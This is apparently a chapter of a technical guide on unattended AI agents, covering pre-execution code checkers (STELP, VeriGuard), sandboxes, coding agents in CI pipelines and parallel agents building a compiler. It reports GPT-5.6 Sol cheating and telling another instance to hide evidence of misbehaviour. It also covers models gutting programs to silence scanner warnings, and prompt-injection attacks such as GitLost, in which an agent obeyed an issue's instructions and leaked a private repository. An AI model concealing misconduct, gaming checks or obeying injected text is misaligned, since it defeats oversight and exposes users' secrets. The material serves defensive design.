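Hidden tests still cover only what their author thought of. The tests for the pylint repair came from the developers' own fix, but they couldn't distinguish two patches that behave differently. A person or a second model has to compare the patch with the original request, or with what users of the program are likely to want.

An agent may try to influence the model that reviews its work. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. The harness should therefore give the reviewer the user's request and the patch directly, without a message from the agent. Text inside the patch could still mislead the reviewer, as code comments did in the injection experiments described in the last section.

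METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, since this made the cheating easier to detect. If a future model is caught much less often, it may be more honest, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think an ordinary pre-release evaluation could distinguish between the two, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A company that only runs the agent has even less access, so detecting fewer cheats is weak evidence that it can relax its checks.

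## STELP: checking and rewriting a program before it runs

A container limits what a program can reach while it runs, and tests check the result afterwards. In *STELP*, Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) describe an executor that also checks the program itself, before and during the run. They developed it at Capital One, an American bank, for systems where having a person review the code isn't practical. They list headless code generation and execution as one of its uses.

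STELP stands for "Secure Transpiler and Executor of LLM-Generated Program". A *transpiler* translates a program from one programming language into another, but STELP's input and output are both Python. It accepts only part of Python, adds limits that the model didn't write, and runs the result.

### Code as a plan of action

When an agent writes code to carry out an action, rather than to deliver the code itself, it often has to run the code as soon as the model has written it. In CodeAct, the Python-based method that Wang and colleagues compared with text and JSON in 2024, one trip-planning program can search for flights, compare the prices in a loop and save the cheapest for later.

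CodeAct also lets an agent use existing Python packages, so nobody has to write a special tool for each job. In one demonstration, a small model trained for CodeAct used three packages to process a data table, fit a statistical model and plot the results. But many packages can open files or contact other computers. STELP gives up much of this flexibility for safety, while keeping the loops and variables that help agents combine tools.

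### From source code to a checked run

Before Python runs a program, it converts the text into a *syntax tree*, which represents the program's structure. The tree for `x = 1 + 3` contains an assignment, which contains the name `x` and an addition of two numbers. STELP builds this tree and checks it against a user-written configuration that specifies which language features, functions, packages and outside tools a program may use. If STELP finds a forbidden element at this stage, it does not run any of the program.

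Otherwise, STELP goes through the tree and runs one statement at a time. It tracks the variables, counts the passes through each loop and stops the program if it exceeds a limit. It checks some function calls only when it reaches them.

Calls to outside tools, such as a database or a booking service, have their own time limits. If a call fails, STELP retries it, waiting longer each time. It sends tool calls through a separate service that runs them in isolation, which reduces the risk of leaking sensitive data.

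When STELP stops a program, it collects the error, its location and the rule the program broke. A second language model turns these details into a short explanation, which the first model uses to rewrite the program.

Shinde and colleagues used this configuration for their safety tests:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Permitted built-in functions | About two dozen, such as `len`, `sorted` and `print` |
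| Permitted packages | Eight from Python's standard library, such as `math` and `random` |
| Explicitly blocked | `exec`, `eval` and `while True` |
| Passes through a loop | At most 100,000 |
| Loops inside loops | At most 5 levels |
| Function calls inside function calls | At most 20 levels |
| Running time | At most 200 ms |

STELP's list of permitted functions excludes `exec` and `eval`. Both run text as code, so a program could use them to run instructions that STELP hasn't checked. The list also excludes `open`, the usual function for reading files.

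### A booking script

Shinde and colleagues illustrate the risk with a flight-booking plan that contains an invented function and an endless loop. A simplified script of this kind might look like this:

```python
flights = search_flights("Boston", "Denver", "3 November")
best = min(flights, key=lambda f: f["price"])
book_flight(best["id"])
upgrade_seat(best["id"])        # the model invented this tool
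while True:
    check_booking(best["id"])
```

Suppose the user adds the three real tools to the test configuration. STELP rejects the script before running it, because the tree contains `while True`. The model reads the explanation and replaces the loop with one that checks the booking ten times.

STELP then starts running the new version. It finds the cheapest flight and books it. At the fourth statement, it detects that `upgrade_seat` isn't a permitted tool and stops. In an example in the paper's appendix, STELP likewise runs a plan's harmless tool calls and stops only when it reaches the forbidden line.

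By then the agent has bought a ticket, and if the model corrects the fourth statement and resubmits the whole script, the agent buys a second one. The automatic retries could cause the same problem if a booking succeeds but the airline's reply gets lost. A designer could reduce this risk by checking every tool name before the first statement runs. The booking tool could also give each request a unique number, so that the airline ignores repeats.

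Some endless loops are harder to spot than `while True`. A loop that runs "while there are flights in the list" never ends if nothing removes them. No program can recognise every endless loop from the code alone, so STELP also needs its limits on time and loop passes. The 200 ms limit is probably too short for a real booking system, though, because its scripts would have to wait for an airline's computers.

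### The results as counts

Shinde and colleagues tested STELP's safety on 634 short Python functions. The 164 safe ones came from the HumanEval benchmark. A Llama model made the other 470 by inserting weaknesses, such as an endless loop or a command that opens a password file, into the safe ones. People then read the samples and removed the incorrect ones.

The researchers ran the same test on CodeShield, a scanner from Meta that looks for insecure patterns in model-written code:

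| | Unsafe samples blocked | Unsafe samples missed | Safe samples allowed | Safe samples blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STELP | 470 (100%) | 0 | 161 (98.1%) | 3 |
| CodeShield | About 320 (68%) | About 150 | About 152 (93%) | About 12 |

STELP caught all 470 samples, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.6%. If it missed a share *p* of similar samples, independently of one another, its chance of catching all 470 would be (1 − *p*)⁴⁷⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the samples are variations on the same 164 functions and one model wrote all the weaknesses.

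The three safe samples that STELP blocked would matter more in practice than in the test, where three-quarters of the samples are unsafe. If only 100 of 10,000 programs were unsafe, STELP would, at the measured rates, block all 100 and about 180 of the 9,900 safe ones. Nearly two-thirds of its refusals would be false alarms, and each false alarm would make the model rewrite a harmless program.

STELP adds little delay to most programs. On 262 code samples, it took a median of 0.19 ms longer than ordinary Python. The mean was 4.93 ms because a few samples were much slower. The worst took an extra 520 ms, about 40% of the total added delay. Long loops probably explain some of the slow cases, since STELP applies its checks on every pass.

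### How demanding the test was

The researchers built the configuration from the smallest set of permissions that let the benchmark's safe samples run, tuned it slightly, and tested it on the same benchmark. The 98.1% therefore shows that permissions can be fitted to these functions, but not how many harmless programs the configuration would block in a new job. A better test would set the permissions using half the functions and measure the results on the other half.

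The recorded reasons for the 470 refusals show how much depended on those permissions:

| Reason for stopping | Samples |
|---|---|
| Function not on the permitted list | 311 |
| `while True` loop | 70 |
| Package not on the permitted list | 22 |
| Time limit | 19 |
| Too many nested loops or function calls | 13 |
| Language feature not on the permitted list | 5 |
| Other errors, such as a wrong data type or division by zero | 30 |

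HumanEval's functions mostly do small calculations or process text. They don't need to open files or contact a website, so a short list of permissions can exclude almost everything dangerous. Real tasks often need riskier functions. If an agent had to read invoices, for example, the developer would have to permit `open` or provide a tool for reading files. The 67 samples in the benchmark's two file-related categories would then be harder to separate from legitimate work.

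The last row of the table counts ordinary errors that would probably have stopped the program in standard Python too. Some of the "unsafe" categories are also less dangerous in Python than in other languages. One example writes to the eleventh position of a list with five entries. In C this can overwrite other data in memory, but Python raises an error and writes nothing.

The researchers asked the Llama model for harmful code that was easy to parse and had comments explaining it, so the samples weren't attempts to evade STELP. An attacker who knew the configuration would look for ways to do harm with the permitted functions, or for a flaw in STELP itself.

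Shinde and colleagues also tested whether STELP runs programs correctly. It produced the expected output for all 361 samples, but they had selected only samples compatible with the configuration. The test is good evidence that STELP executes permitted code faithfully, but it doesn't measure how much ordinary Python the configuration excludes.

### What CodeShield is for

CodeShield's rules describe bad code, whereas STELP's configuration mostly describes permitted code. A scanner like CodeShield therefore misses any danger its rules don't cover, while a list of permissions blocks anything its author didn't foresee, including harmless code.

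CodeShield also does a somewhat different job. Meta's documentation, *CodeShield*, describes it as a scanner for insecure coding practices in eight programming languages. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that copies an insecure database query from a popular web post. CodeShield rejects the patch until the agent writes the query safely. This protects the people who will use the finished program, but catching an endless loop in a throwaway script is outside CodeShield's main purpose.

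CodeShield first runs a quick scan, which takes about 60 ms and settles about 90% of cases. The rest go to a slower scan that takes about 300 ms on average. Chennabasappa and colleagues report a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%, and warn that CodeShield isn't comprehensive. Both figures are dated, since they already appeared in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), for which researchers labelled 50 model-written samples per language by hand.

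The benchmark in the STELP paper put CodeShield at a disadvantage. According to the paper's feature comparison, CodeShield covers only two of the 12 categories, and those two contain 80 of the 470 unsafe samples. But it blocked about 320 of the unsafe samples, so at least 240 or so came from categories it supposedly doesn't cover. Its rules may apply more widely than the comparison suggests, or something else in the samples may have triggered the block.

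The same comparison also lists weak password hashing, unsafe system commands and unsafe database queries as categories that both systems cover, but the benchmark includes none of them. STELP's test configuration might do badly on weak hashing, because it permits `hashlib`, which contains both weak and strong methods.

Scanners can also miss most of the flaws in finished software. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) tested Semgrep, whose rule format CodeShield uses, and Bandit, a Python scanner. On one benchmark, the two flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. A list of permissions wouldn't necessarily do better. For example, a program that doesn't check who is logged in may contain only permitted operations.

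### Repairs that satisfy the checker

Shinde and colleagues also tested whether a model could use STELP's feedback to repair its code. Llama 3.3 70B repaired 90.2% of the samples in under two retries, or about 424 samples if the test used all 470 unsafe ones. About 8% needed more than ten retries. Shinde and colleagues attribute most of these cases to the model's limited ability. If they are right, a newer model should do better.

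The researchers want a repair to produce a harmless program that fits STELP's configuration, and they tell the model to preserve the original logic. But a repaired program can pass STELP's checks and still do the wrong thing. For instance, the model could repair the booking script by deleting the line that books the flight.

Experiments by Lunghi and colleagues show why an independent test matters. They gave three models scanner warnings and used several methods to help them improve their code. On a benchmark of tasks that tend to trigger warnings, the share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. A separate judge of security found a significant improvement in only two of them, so the models had mostly learned to satisfy the scanner.

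Sometimes the models broke a program to remove a warning. In another benchmark, each task required a server to accept connections from outside its container, and the scanner flagged this setting as a risk. The models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though their instructions gave the task priority over the scanner's advice. A headless loop should therefore rerun the task's own tests after every repair.

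Feedback can still help when the warning is right and the fix is small. In one of their methods, the harness scans the code after each line, deletes the flagged part and adds the warning to the model's instructions. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, this raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%, and used 1.7 times as many tokens. A method that repeatedly repaired finished programs reached 66.2% but used 9.8 times as many.

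### When the permitted call is wrong

STELP's configuration can allow `book_flight` and reject `upgrade_seat`. It can also reject invalid arguments, such as a number where the tool expects text. But if the model books the right flight on the wrong day, every part of the program may be valid, so preventing this mistake requires a rule about the task.

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, developed a system at Google for enforcing such rules. A user states a policy in ordinary language, and a language model turns it into a short Python function that allows or refuses actions. For a policy that forbids fares above $500, the function could be:

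```python
def policy(arguments):
    if arguments["price"] > 500:
        return False, "The fare is over the limit"
    return True, "The fare is within the limit"
```

The model also writes a *contract* for the function, consisting of conditions that must hold before it runs and conditions that must hold afterwards. Computer scientists write this as

{C_pre} p {C_post}

This means that if C_pre is true before the function *p* runs, C_post is true when it finishes. Here C_pre could be that the price is a number, and C_post that the function refuses every price above 500. VeriGuard first tests the function on examples, then uses a program called Nagini to try to prove that the function meets the contract. A proof covers every number, whereas tests might cover only prices of 499, 500 and 501. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and revises the function.

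All of this happens before the agent starts work. During the run, VeriGuard applies the finished policy function to each action the agent proposes. The proof covers only this function, so the agent's own code can still contain bugs.

The proof also depends on two steps that the verifier can't check. First, the contract has to express what the user meant, and "$500" might mean the fare for each passenger or for the whole family. VeriGuard can ask the user about such ambiguities, but without a user it chooses the most plausible reading. Second, a language model extracts the price from the agent's messages during the run. If it extracts $260 instead of $620, the function works as proved but approves a fare over the limit.

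This design suits headless work if a person reviews the policy in advance. Reviewing the policy takes less time than reviewing every action, and the same policy can apply to many runs.

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard against prompt injection and other attacks on agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 51.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence and none with VeriGuard. A simpler defence, in which a language model checked whether each action broke the policy, also stopped every attack, but the agent completed 40.2% of its tasks under it, compared with 63.3% under VeriGuard.

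The proofs may have contributed little to that result. When the researchers added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, attack success had already reached zero before they added formal verification. What VeriGuard did after finding a violation made a large difference to the number of completed tasks:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
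| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Explain it and also block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

An explanation helped the agent finish its work, but the agent also needed a firm block. STELP similarly combines the two. The VeriGuard tests used 2025 models, so the rates may be different now, but the comparison of responses is still useful to designers.

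### Restricted language or sandbox

Other systems also restrict the language, including smolagents, an open-source agent library from the AI company Hugging Face. Its local executor, like STELP, goes through the syntax tree one operation at a time. According to Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, the executor limits packages and built-in functions and stops a program after 30 seconds by default. In its guide to secure execution, Hugging Face warns that no solution is completely safe.

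INCIBE's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports a vulnerability in one version of smolagents that let attackers escape the restricted environment and run code on the host. Hugging Face recommends a container or a remote sandbox for anyone who needs true isolation.

*SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for studying genetic sequences, likewise acknowledges that its restrictions mainly prevent accidents and casual misuse, and that only isolating the process would stop a patient attacker. It inspects the syntax tree of each model-written function and then compiles that same tree, so the code that runs is exactly the code that passed. It also counts the functions it rejects, which alerts the developers when a prompt starts to produce unusable code.

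Interpreters for restricted languages start faster than containers. Monty, an interpreter for a subset of Python, lets programs reach files or the network only through functions that the developer provides. Its maker, Pydantic, reports in *Monty* that it took 1.2 ms to start a new sandbox and complete a test run, compared with 900 ms for a local Docker container. At those speeds, 50 scripts would take 0.06 seconds in Monty and 45 seconds in 50 new containers. Reusing one container would save time but weaken the isolation between scripts. Version 0.0.21 of Monty is still experimental, according to its documentation (docs.rs, *monty 0.0.21*).

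The difference matters most when an agent runs many short scripts with a fixed set of tools, as a booking assistant might, and much less when an agent spends an hour repairing software. A sandbox is the better choice for software repair because the agent needs a command shell, the project's packages and permission to run its tests, and a restricted language would block most of that work.

The booking assistant can also use both. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) recommends a container or virtual machine with no network access by default, and a check that rejects calls outside a permitted list. The check catches invented functions early and can give the model feedback on what to change. If a program gets past the check, the container still limits what the code can reach. The assistant's booking tool can run outside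 the container and enforce the $500 limit, so the script never has direct access to the airline account.

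## Coding agents inside automated build pipelines

Many software teams can run a repair agent unattended on the server they already use for *continuous integration* (CI), the practice of building and testing software whenever someone changes it. When a developer submits a change, the CI server starts a clean machine, copies the project onto it, installs the required packages and runs the tests. A few minutes later the developer learns whether the change broke anything. Some teams also have the server publish the software if the tests pass, which is called *continuous deployment* (CD). The whole sequence is called a *pipeline*.

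Pipelines ran unattended long before language models existed, but they ran fixed scripts. When a test fails, a script can report it, but a person has to find the cause. Coding agents can now do some of this work. Anthropic's *CI/CD integration and deployment*, a lesson for engineers, recommends starting with jobs that only read, such as explaining a failed build, and adding jobs that change code later.

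### One command and no terminal

Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI can each run in a pipeline as a single command:

```
claude -p  "Explain why the build failed"
codex exec "Explain why the build failed"
gemini -p  "Explain why the build failed"
```

The command starts the agent, runs the loop until it stops, and prints the answer. Another program can supply the build log and save the answer. According to OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode*, Codex sends progress reports and its final answer to separate output channels, so a script can save only the answer.

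GitHub, a code-hosting service, runs pipelines through GitHub Actions. A *workflow* is a file that lists jobs and the events that start them, and each job runs on a machine called a *runner*. Workflows can include *actions*, which are ready-made components that other people maintain. All three companies offer an action for their agents. According to Google's *Meet your new AI coding teammate*, the company made its action after using Gemini CLI to sort problem reports and review changes in the tool's own repository.

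Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced in *An important update* that Gemini CLI would stop serving free, Pro and Ultra users on 18 June 2026. Organisations with a licence and people with paid API keys keep their access, and Google is directing everyone else to a new tool, Antigravity CLI. A pipeline that relied on a free account would have stopped working that day.

### From an issue to a pull request

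On GitHub, an *issue* is a problem report or a request, and on most public projects anyone with an account can open one. A *pull request* is a proposed change, which a maintainer can review and *merge* into the main version of the code.

Suppose a customer in Germany opens an issue about `parse_price`, the function from the first section, because it reads `1,50` as 150. A pipeline could handle the issue like this:

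| What happens in the pipeline | What a person used to do at this point |
|---|---|
| The new issue starts a workflow | Decide whether the issue deserves any work |
| A script copies the issue's text into the prompt | Interpret the text and ignore anything suspicious |
| The agent edits the function and runs the tests | Choose each command before running it |
| The agent stops, and the harness saves its changes as a patch | Decide that the work is finished |
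| A second job turns the patch into a pull request | Check the patch and submit it under their own name |
| A maintainer reviews the pull request and merges it | The same |

The agent can learn from the issue, but not from the tests, that some customers write prices with a decimal comma. It still has to guess whether `1,200` means 1200 or 1.2. A designer could let the agent post the question as a comment and end the run. Claude Code and Codex can resume an earlier session, so the answer could arrive a day later, provided the workflow saves the session's files before the runner is deleted.

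OpenAI's documentation includes a complete workflow that starts from a failed build instead of an issue. The first job runs Codex with read-only access to the repository and saves the edits as a patch file. The second job can write to the repository, but it has no OpenAI key and never runs the agent. It applies the patch and opens a pull request with a note asking people to review the changes before merging.

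### Decisions to make before the run

Coding agents start with different default permissions. Codex can read files but can't change them unless the developer allows it. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode denies everything except a list of permitted actions and a set of read-only commands. In an unattended run, Docker's agent rejects every tool call unless someone has set a policy.

A single space can change what these rules permit. In Claude Code, `Bash(git diff *)` permits `git diff`, which shows changes to files. Without the space before the asterisk, it also permits `git diff-index`, a different command. Docker's *Running Agents Headless & in CI* warns that such rules match the text of a command and can't determine what it will do. Docker therefore uses them to catch obvious mistakes and relies on a sandbox for security.

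An agent that keeps retrying a denied action can also waste the rest of the run. Anthropic provides a setting that tells the model that nobody can approve the action and that it shouldn't try again. Claude Code's final output can list the denials, so a script can distinguish an agent that found no repair from one that needed a forbidden command.

Limits on time and money apply to each run, but a pipeline may start hundreds of runs. GitHub's *Fix with Copilot for failing Actions now in Pro, Pro+, and Max* links to a warning that agents running on every pull request can quietly build up large bills. If each run is capped at 50 cents and a project receives 40 pull requests a day, each with five updates, the agent can still run 200 times and cost $100 a day. If the workflow starts on every new issue, strangers can spend the owner's money by opening issues.

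The next step in the pipeline is a program, so it needs output it can parse. All three tools can return JSON, and Claude Code and Codex also accept a schema that specifies the fields, so the output might be `{"status": "fixed", "tests_passed": 214}`. The schema guarantees the format of the answer but not its truth, so the pipeline should rerun the tests itself.

Exit codes tell the script whether the run worked. Google's *Headless mode reference* lists four for Gemini CLI:

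| Exit code | Meaning | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Success | Check the result |
| 1 | General error or failed connection to the model | Try again later |
| 42 | Invalid prompt or settings | Correct the workflow |
| 53 | The agent reached its turn limit | Give it a smaller task or a higher limit |

The responses in the last column are suggestions, not part of Google's reference. The programming podcast OCDevel points out that a script can't detect a model's refusal from Claude Code's exit code. Missing tools are easier to detect. In Codex, a developer can mark a tool server as required, and the run then ends with an error if that server fails to start. Claude Code, however, skips a server with an invalid configuration and continues, as the first section described.

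### Text from strangers, secrets and write access

The run that repairs `parse_price` reads text from a stranger, holds at least one secret (the key that pays for the model) and can change the repository. Each of these is ordinary on its own. Together they let someone use prompt injection to steer an agent that has something worth stealing and a way to send it out. Removing any one of the three limits the damage:

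| If the run has no | An attacker can't | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text from strangers | Give the agent instructions through an issue | The agent makes its own mistakes, or installs a malicious package |
| Secrets | Steal passwords or private data | The agent proposes bad changes or floods the project with comments |
| Way to write or send data | Publish a secret or alter the code | The agent wastes money or gives a misleading answer that someone trusts |

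"Write access" has to include posting comments and connecting to the internet, because an agent that can't change code can still put a password in a public comment. Private source code also counts as a secret, even if it contains no passwords.

Text from strangers is the hardest to remove, because reading it is often the purpose of the job. Restricting who can start a run helps only partly. By default, only people with write access to the repository can start OpenAI's action, but one of them may start it on an issue that a stranger wrote. *Codex GitHub Action* therefore advises checking such text for hidden comments before the agent reads it.

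OpenAI warns developers not to expose their OpenAI key to a whole job that runs the project's code, because any test, installation script or compromised action in that job could read it. OpenAI's action keeps the key in a separate proxy program and removes the runner's administrator rights before Codex starts. Removing those rights is still necessary when Codex is set to read-only, because an agent that had them could read a secret from the machine's memory. OpenAI's *non interactive mode*, a Chinese version of the documentation, recommends short-lived identity tokens instead of stored keys where the CI system supports them.

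### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, attackers put malicious code into the supply chain of Nx, a popular program for managing many projects in one repository. Developers received the code as part of software they trusted. According to @IT, a Japanese technology site, the code instructed AI agents on the developers' own computers to look for GitHub tokens and SSH keys (which give access to other computers), then sent what they found to the attackers.

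The attack didn't need a flaw in the agents, since a coding agent normally has the same access to files as its user. Headless modes probably make such an attack easier, because any script that can run a command can start an agent. Deleting the malicious package doesn't undo the theft, because stolen keys keep working until their owners replace them. An agent confined to a sandbox without keys would not have found any.

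Attackers can also compromise a pipeline without using an agent. In May 2026, attackers altered `actions-cool/issues-helper`, a popular GitHub action, so that it stole credentials from the pipelines that ran it. Workflows usually refer to an action by a *tag*, a label such as a version number, that the action's owner can move to different code. The attackers moved every `issues-helper` tag, and 15 tags of a second action, to malicious code. GitHub disabled access to the repository. The Hacker News' *Popular GitHub Action Tags Redirected to Imposter Commit to Steal CI/CD Credentials* (2026) reports that the only unaffected workflows were those that referred to a known-good version of the code by its full identifier, which can't be moved.

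On 1 September 2026, someone tried to attack many pipelines at once. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises research by the security company Radware, which found at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories. Most of them appeared within 43 minutes. They could work only where a workflow pasted the text directly into a command, and Radware found evidence of this in two cases. It couldn't tell whether the attackers had changed any code. Two successes in at least 83 attempts is a low rate, but posting an issue takes almost no effort.

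The remedy is to treat such text as data and to limit the permissions and secrets of any job that handles it. From 2 December 2026, GitHub will also block the `pull_request_target` event in public repositories unless their owners explicitly allow it. Workflows that use this event can give an outsider's pull request access to the project's secrets.

Researchers have found weaknesses in the agent vendors' own pipelines too. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security on repositories belonging to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets because the harness approved a command that looked safe and then published the output by default. Anthropic fixed each flaw Meged reported and paid him for it, but he found new ways to extract secrets over several rounds.

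Google's Gemini CLI failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had set, and the resulting advisory has the highest possible severity score, 10.0. In Codex, a later stage of a workflow could trust files that an earlier stage had left in a shared folder. OpenAI advises running Codex as the last step of a job, which protects the rest of that job but not other jobs that use the same files.

### GitHub separates the agent from the step that writes

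GitHub's Agentic Workflows divide the work so that the agent never has permission to change anything on GitHub. GitHub (2026) released them as a public preview on 11 June 2026. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and a compiler turns this into a workflow with fixed permissions. The compiler also replaces action tags with exact identifiers, which protects against attacks like the one on `issues-helper`.

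GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) states the starting assumption, that the agent will try to read, write and send things it shouldn't. A run then goes through these steps:

1. GitHub cleans the text of the issue. For example, it removes links to sites outside a permitted list and disables mentions that would notify other users.
2. The agent works in a container with read-only access to the repository. A firewall limits which websites it can contact. Separate containers hold the key for the model and the keys for outside tools.
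3. When the agent wants to open a pull request or post a comment, it can only add a request to a file.
4. After the agent stops, ordinary programs check the file. They reject any kind of action that the developer didn't allow, enforce limits such as three pull requests per run, and remove secrets and unwanted links.
5. A second model looks for leaked secrets and malicious code in the requests and the patch. If it finds any, the workflow ends.
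6. Separate jobs, each with only the write permission it needs, carry out the approved requests.

The checks in the fourth step are stronger in one respect than those in the fifth. A limit of three pull requests applies regardless of what the agent has read, whereas text in a patch can mislead the second model. GitHub's *Security Architecture* explains that this model is by default the same one that powers the agent, so it may also make the same mistakes as the agent.

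Agents need compilers and other software, and copying all of it into the container would be slow to maintain. As a compromise, GitHub gives the agent a read-only view of much of the runner's file system and hides selected parts of it.

In July 2026, the security company Noma showed that an agent could still leak data through this system, in an attack named GitLost. Its researchers posted an ordinary-looking issue containing instructions in a public repository. The agent followed them, read a private repository belonging to the same organisation and published its contents. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) calls this a critical vulnerability, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the workflow as misconfigured.

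Both descriptions are reasonable. The workflow gave the agent more access than a job on a public repository should have, and GitHub acknowledges in its documentation that the later checks don't protect against badly assigned permissions. But a system designed to handle strangers' text should make that mistake difficult. A filter that searches for passwords would also have trouble detecting ordinary source code, because it doesn't look like a secret. The most reliable remedy is to deny workflows that read public issues any access to private repositories.

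GitHub's position on merging agents' pull requests seems to have changed. At launch, ITdaily's *GitHub launches Agentic Workflows for automated repository management* reported that a person always had to approve them. GitHub's current reference, *Safe Outputs*, states that some configurations can merge pull requests automatically. Whether anyone reviews the change therefore depends on the project's settings.

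### Phoenix tests the change and leaves the merge to a person

*Phoenix* (Koech, Adam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Carnegie Mellon University that always stops at a pull request. It starts when someone adds the label `ai:ready` to an issue, so a person still chooses the work. Six agents then plan the repair, try to reproduce the fault with a new test, write the code, run the tests, diagnose failures and open the pull request. If the tests fail, the agents get at most two more attempts. Phoenix then changes the label to `ai:review` or `ai:failed`.

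Many real projects have tests that already fail, so Phoenix can't simply demand that everything pass. It runs the tests on the original code as well. If *B* is the set of tests that fail before the change and *P* is the set that fail after it, Phoenix accepts the change when

P \ B = ∅

This means that every test that fails after the patch also failed before it. Suppose tests 3 and 8 fail on the original code. Phoenix accepts a patch that leaves only test 3 failing, but rejects one that leaves tests 3 and 11 failing, even though test 8 now passes. The rule is sensible, but it can miss further damage to whatever test 3 checks, because test 3 was already failing.

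Koech and colleagues first tested Phoenix with Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) on 24 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, three from each of eight Python projects. It solved 18, or 75%. The paper's list of contributions gives two other percentages, but the per-project results add up to 18. With only 24 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 88%. Five of the six failures ended with the label `ai:failed`, and the other ran out of time, so every run that finished with a pull request passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

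Results on 42 recent issues from 14 open-source projects were much less clear. None of the 42 changes caused a new test failure, but when the researchers read the pull requests, they found that about half didn't fix the problem. These put generic code in files that Phoenix had invented, such as `src/core/config.py`, and a new file can't break any tests if the rest of the program never uses it. Phoenix couldn't run the tests for the nine issues in Java projects, so the researchers only inspected that code.

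The misplaced files came mostly from Phoenix's file search, which is an ordinary program, rather than from the model. The search compares words in the issue with file names, and if nothing matches, the planning agent makes up a location. A newer model might catch the problem, but a better search would fix it more directly, and Koech and colleagues plan to add one. Phoenix also cuts each issue to 1,500 characters and removes error traces, because long ones triggered a firewall in front of the model. Those traces often name the file that needs fixing.

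### What review at the end can't catch

A maintainer who reads Phoenix's pull requests carefully should notice a useless new file, but reviewing 21 such pull requests at 15 minutes each would take more than five hours. Merging one carelessly would add the file and also mark the bug as fixed, because each pull request contains a line that makes GitHub close the original issue.

Other problems never appear in the patch. An agent can send a password to an outside server and still propose a change that looks correct. Review also happens after the code has run, because the agent had to run it to test it. Opening the pull request may start another CI job, which runs the new code again before anyone has read it. That job needs the same protection as the agent's own, including a sandbox and no unnecessary secrets.

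End-of-run review works only for effects that the system can hold back until a person approves or rejects them. A patch is easy to hold back, and so is a comment if the system stores it before posting, as GitHub's system does. Publishing new software to customers takes effect immediately, so a person has to decide before the agent publishes it.

Anthropic's lesson shows how to do this for an insurer's customer portal. The agent can release software freely to a development system. Once someone has approved the merge, it can also release a version to the staging system, a private copy for final tests. It can then measure the error rate there and restore the previous version if more than 1% of requests to any part of the portal fail. A named release manager must approve any release to customers. If the program that checks for this approval fails, Claude Code blocks the release.

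For tools from an outside MCP server, Claude Code's permission rules can specify the server and the tool but not the details of a request. If staging and the live system shared one server, a rule that allows "release" would allow releases to both. The example therefore uses a separate tool server for each, and the staging job has only the staging server's password. The agent can still restore an earlier version of the live system without asking, because the team has approved that step in advance and regularly rehearses it in staging.

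## Parallel agents that write a whole program: a C compiler and the Bun port

The pipelines in the last section produce one patch at a time, which a maintainer can read before merging. In 2026, developers also left groups of agents running for days to write programs too large for one person to review line by line. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used 16 copies of Claude to write a C compiler. Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript tool Bun, used about 64 copies at a time to translate Bun into another programming language.

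### Sixteen agents and a folder of lock files

A compiler turns source code into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini asked agents for a compiler, written in Rust without outside libraries, that could compile the Linux kernel. The agents worked in Docker containers without internet access, and Carlini turned off approval prompts.

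A Claude Code session eventually stops, often to wait for an answer from the user, so Carlini put the headless command in an endless loop that starts a new session whenever the old one ends. One agent accidentally ended its loop by killing the shell that ran the loop.

Carlini used no orchestrator, and the agents didn't send one another messages. They coordinated through a shared repository managed by Git, a program that records versions of files and combines changes from several people. A session went roughly like this:

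1. The agent copies the latest version of the project and reads the notes from earlier sessions.
2. It picks a task, usually the next obvious problem, and claims it by adding a small file such as `parse_if_statement.txt` to a folder called `current_tasks`.
3. It writes code and runs tests.
4. It merges the other agents' latest changes into its own copy, resolves any conflicts, uploads the result and removes its claim.

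If two agents claim the same task, Git accepts the first upload and rejects the second, because the second agent's copy is out of date. That agent has to fetch the new version, which contains the other claim, and choose another task.

Each new session starts with no memory of the previous ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep progress files up to date. An agent stuck on a bug would often write down the approaches that had failed. Carlini also gave a few agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or maintaining documentation. Most chose their own work, unlike the agents in ChatDev and MetaGPT, which have fixed roles.

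### Using GCC to divide the work

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He kept the test output to a few lines to save space in the context, and added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests, because agents would otherwise spend hours on the full set. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same for each one, so an agent could tell when a change had broken something. If 16 agents each drew 10% independently, together they would cover about 81% of the tests.

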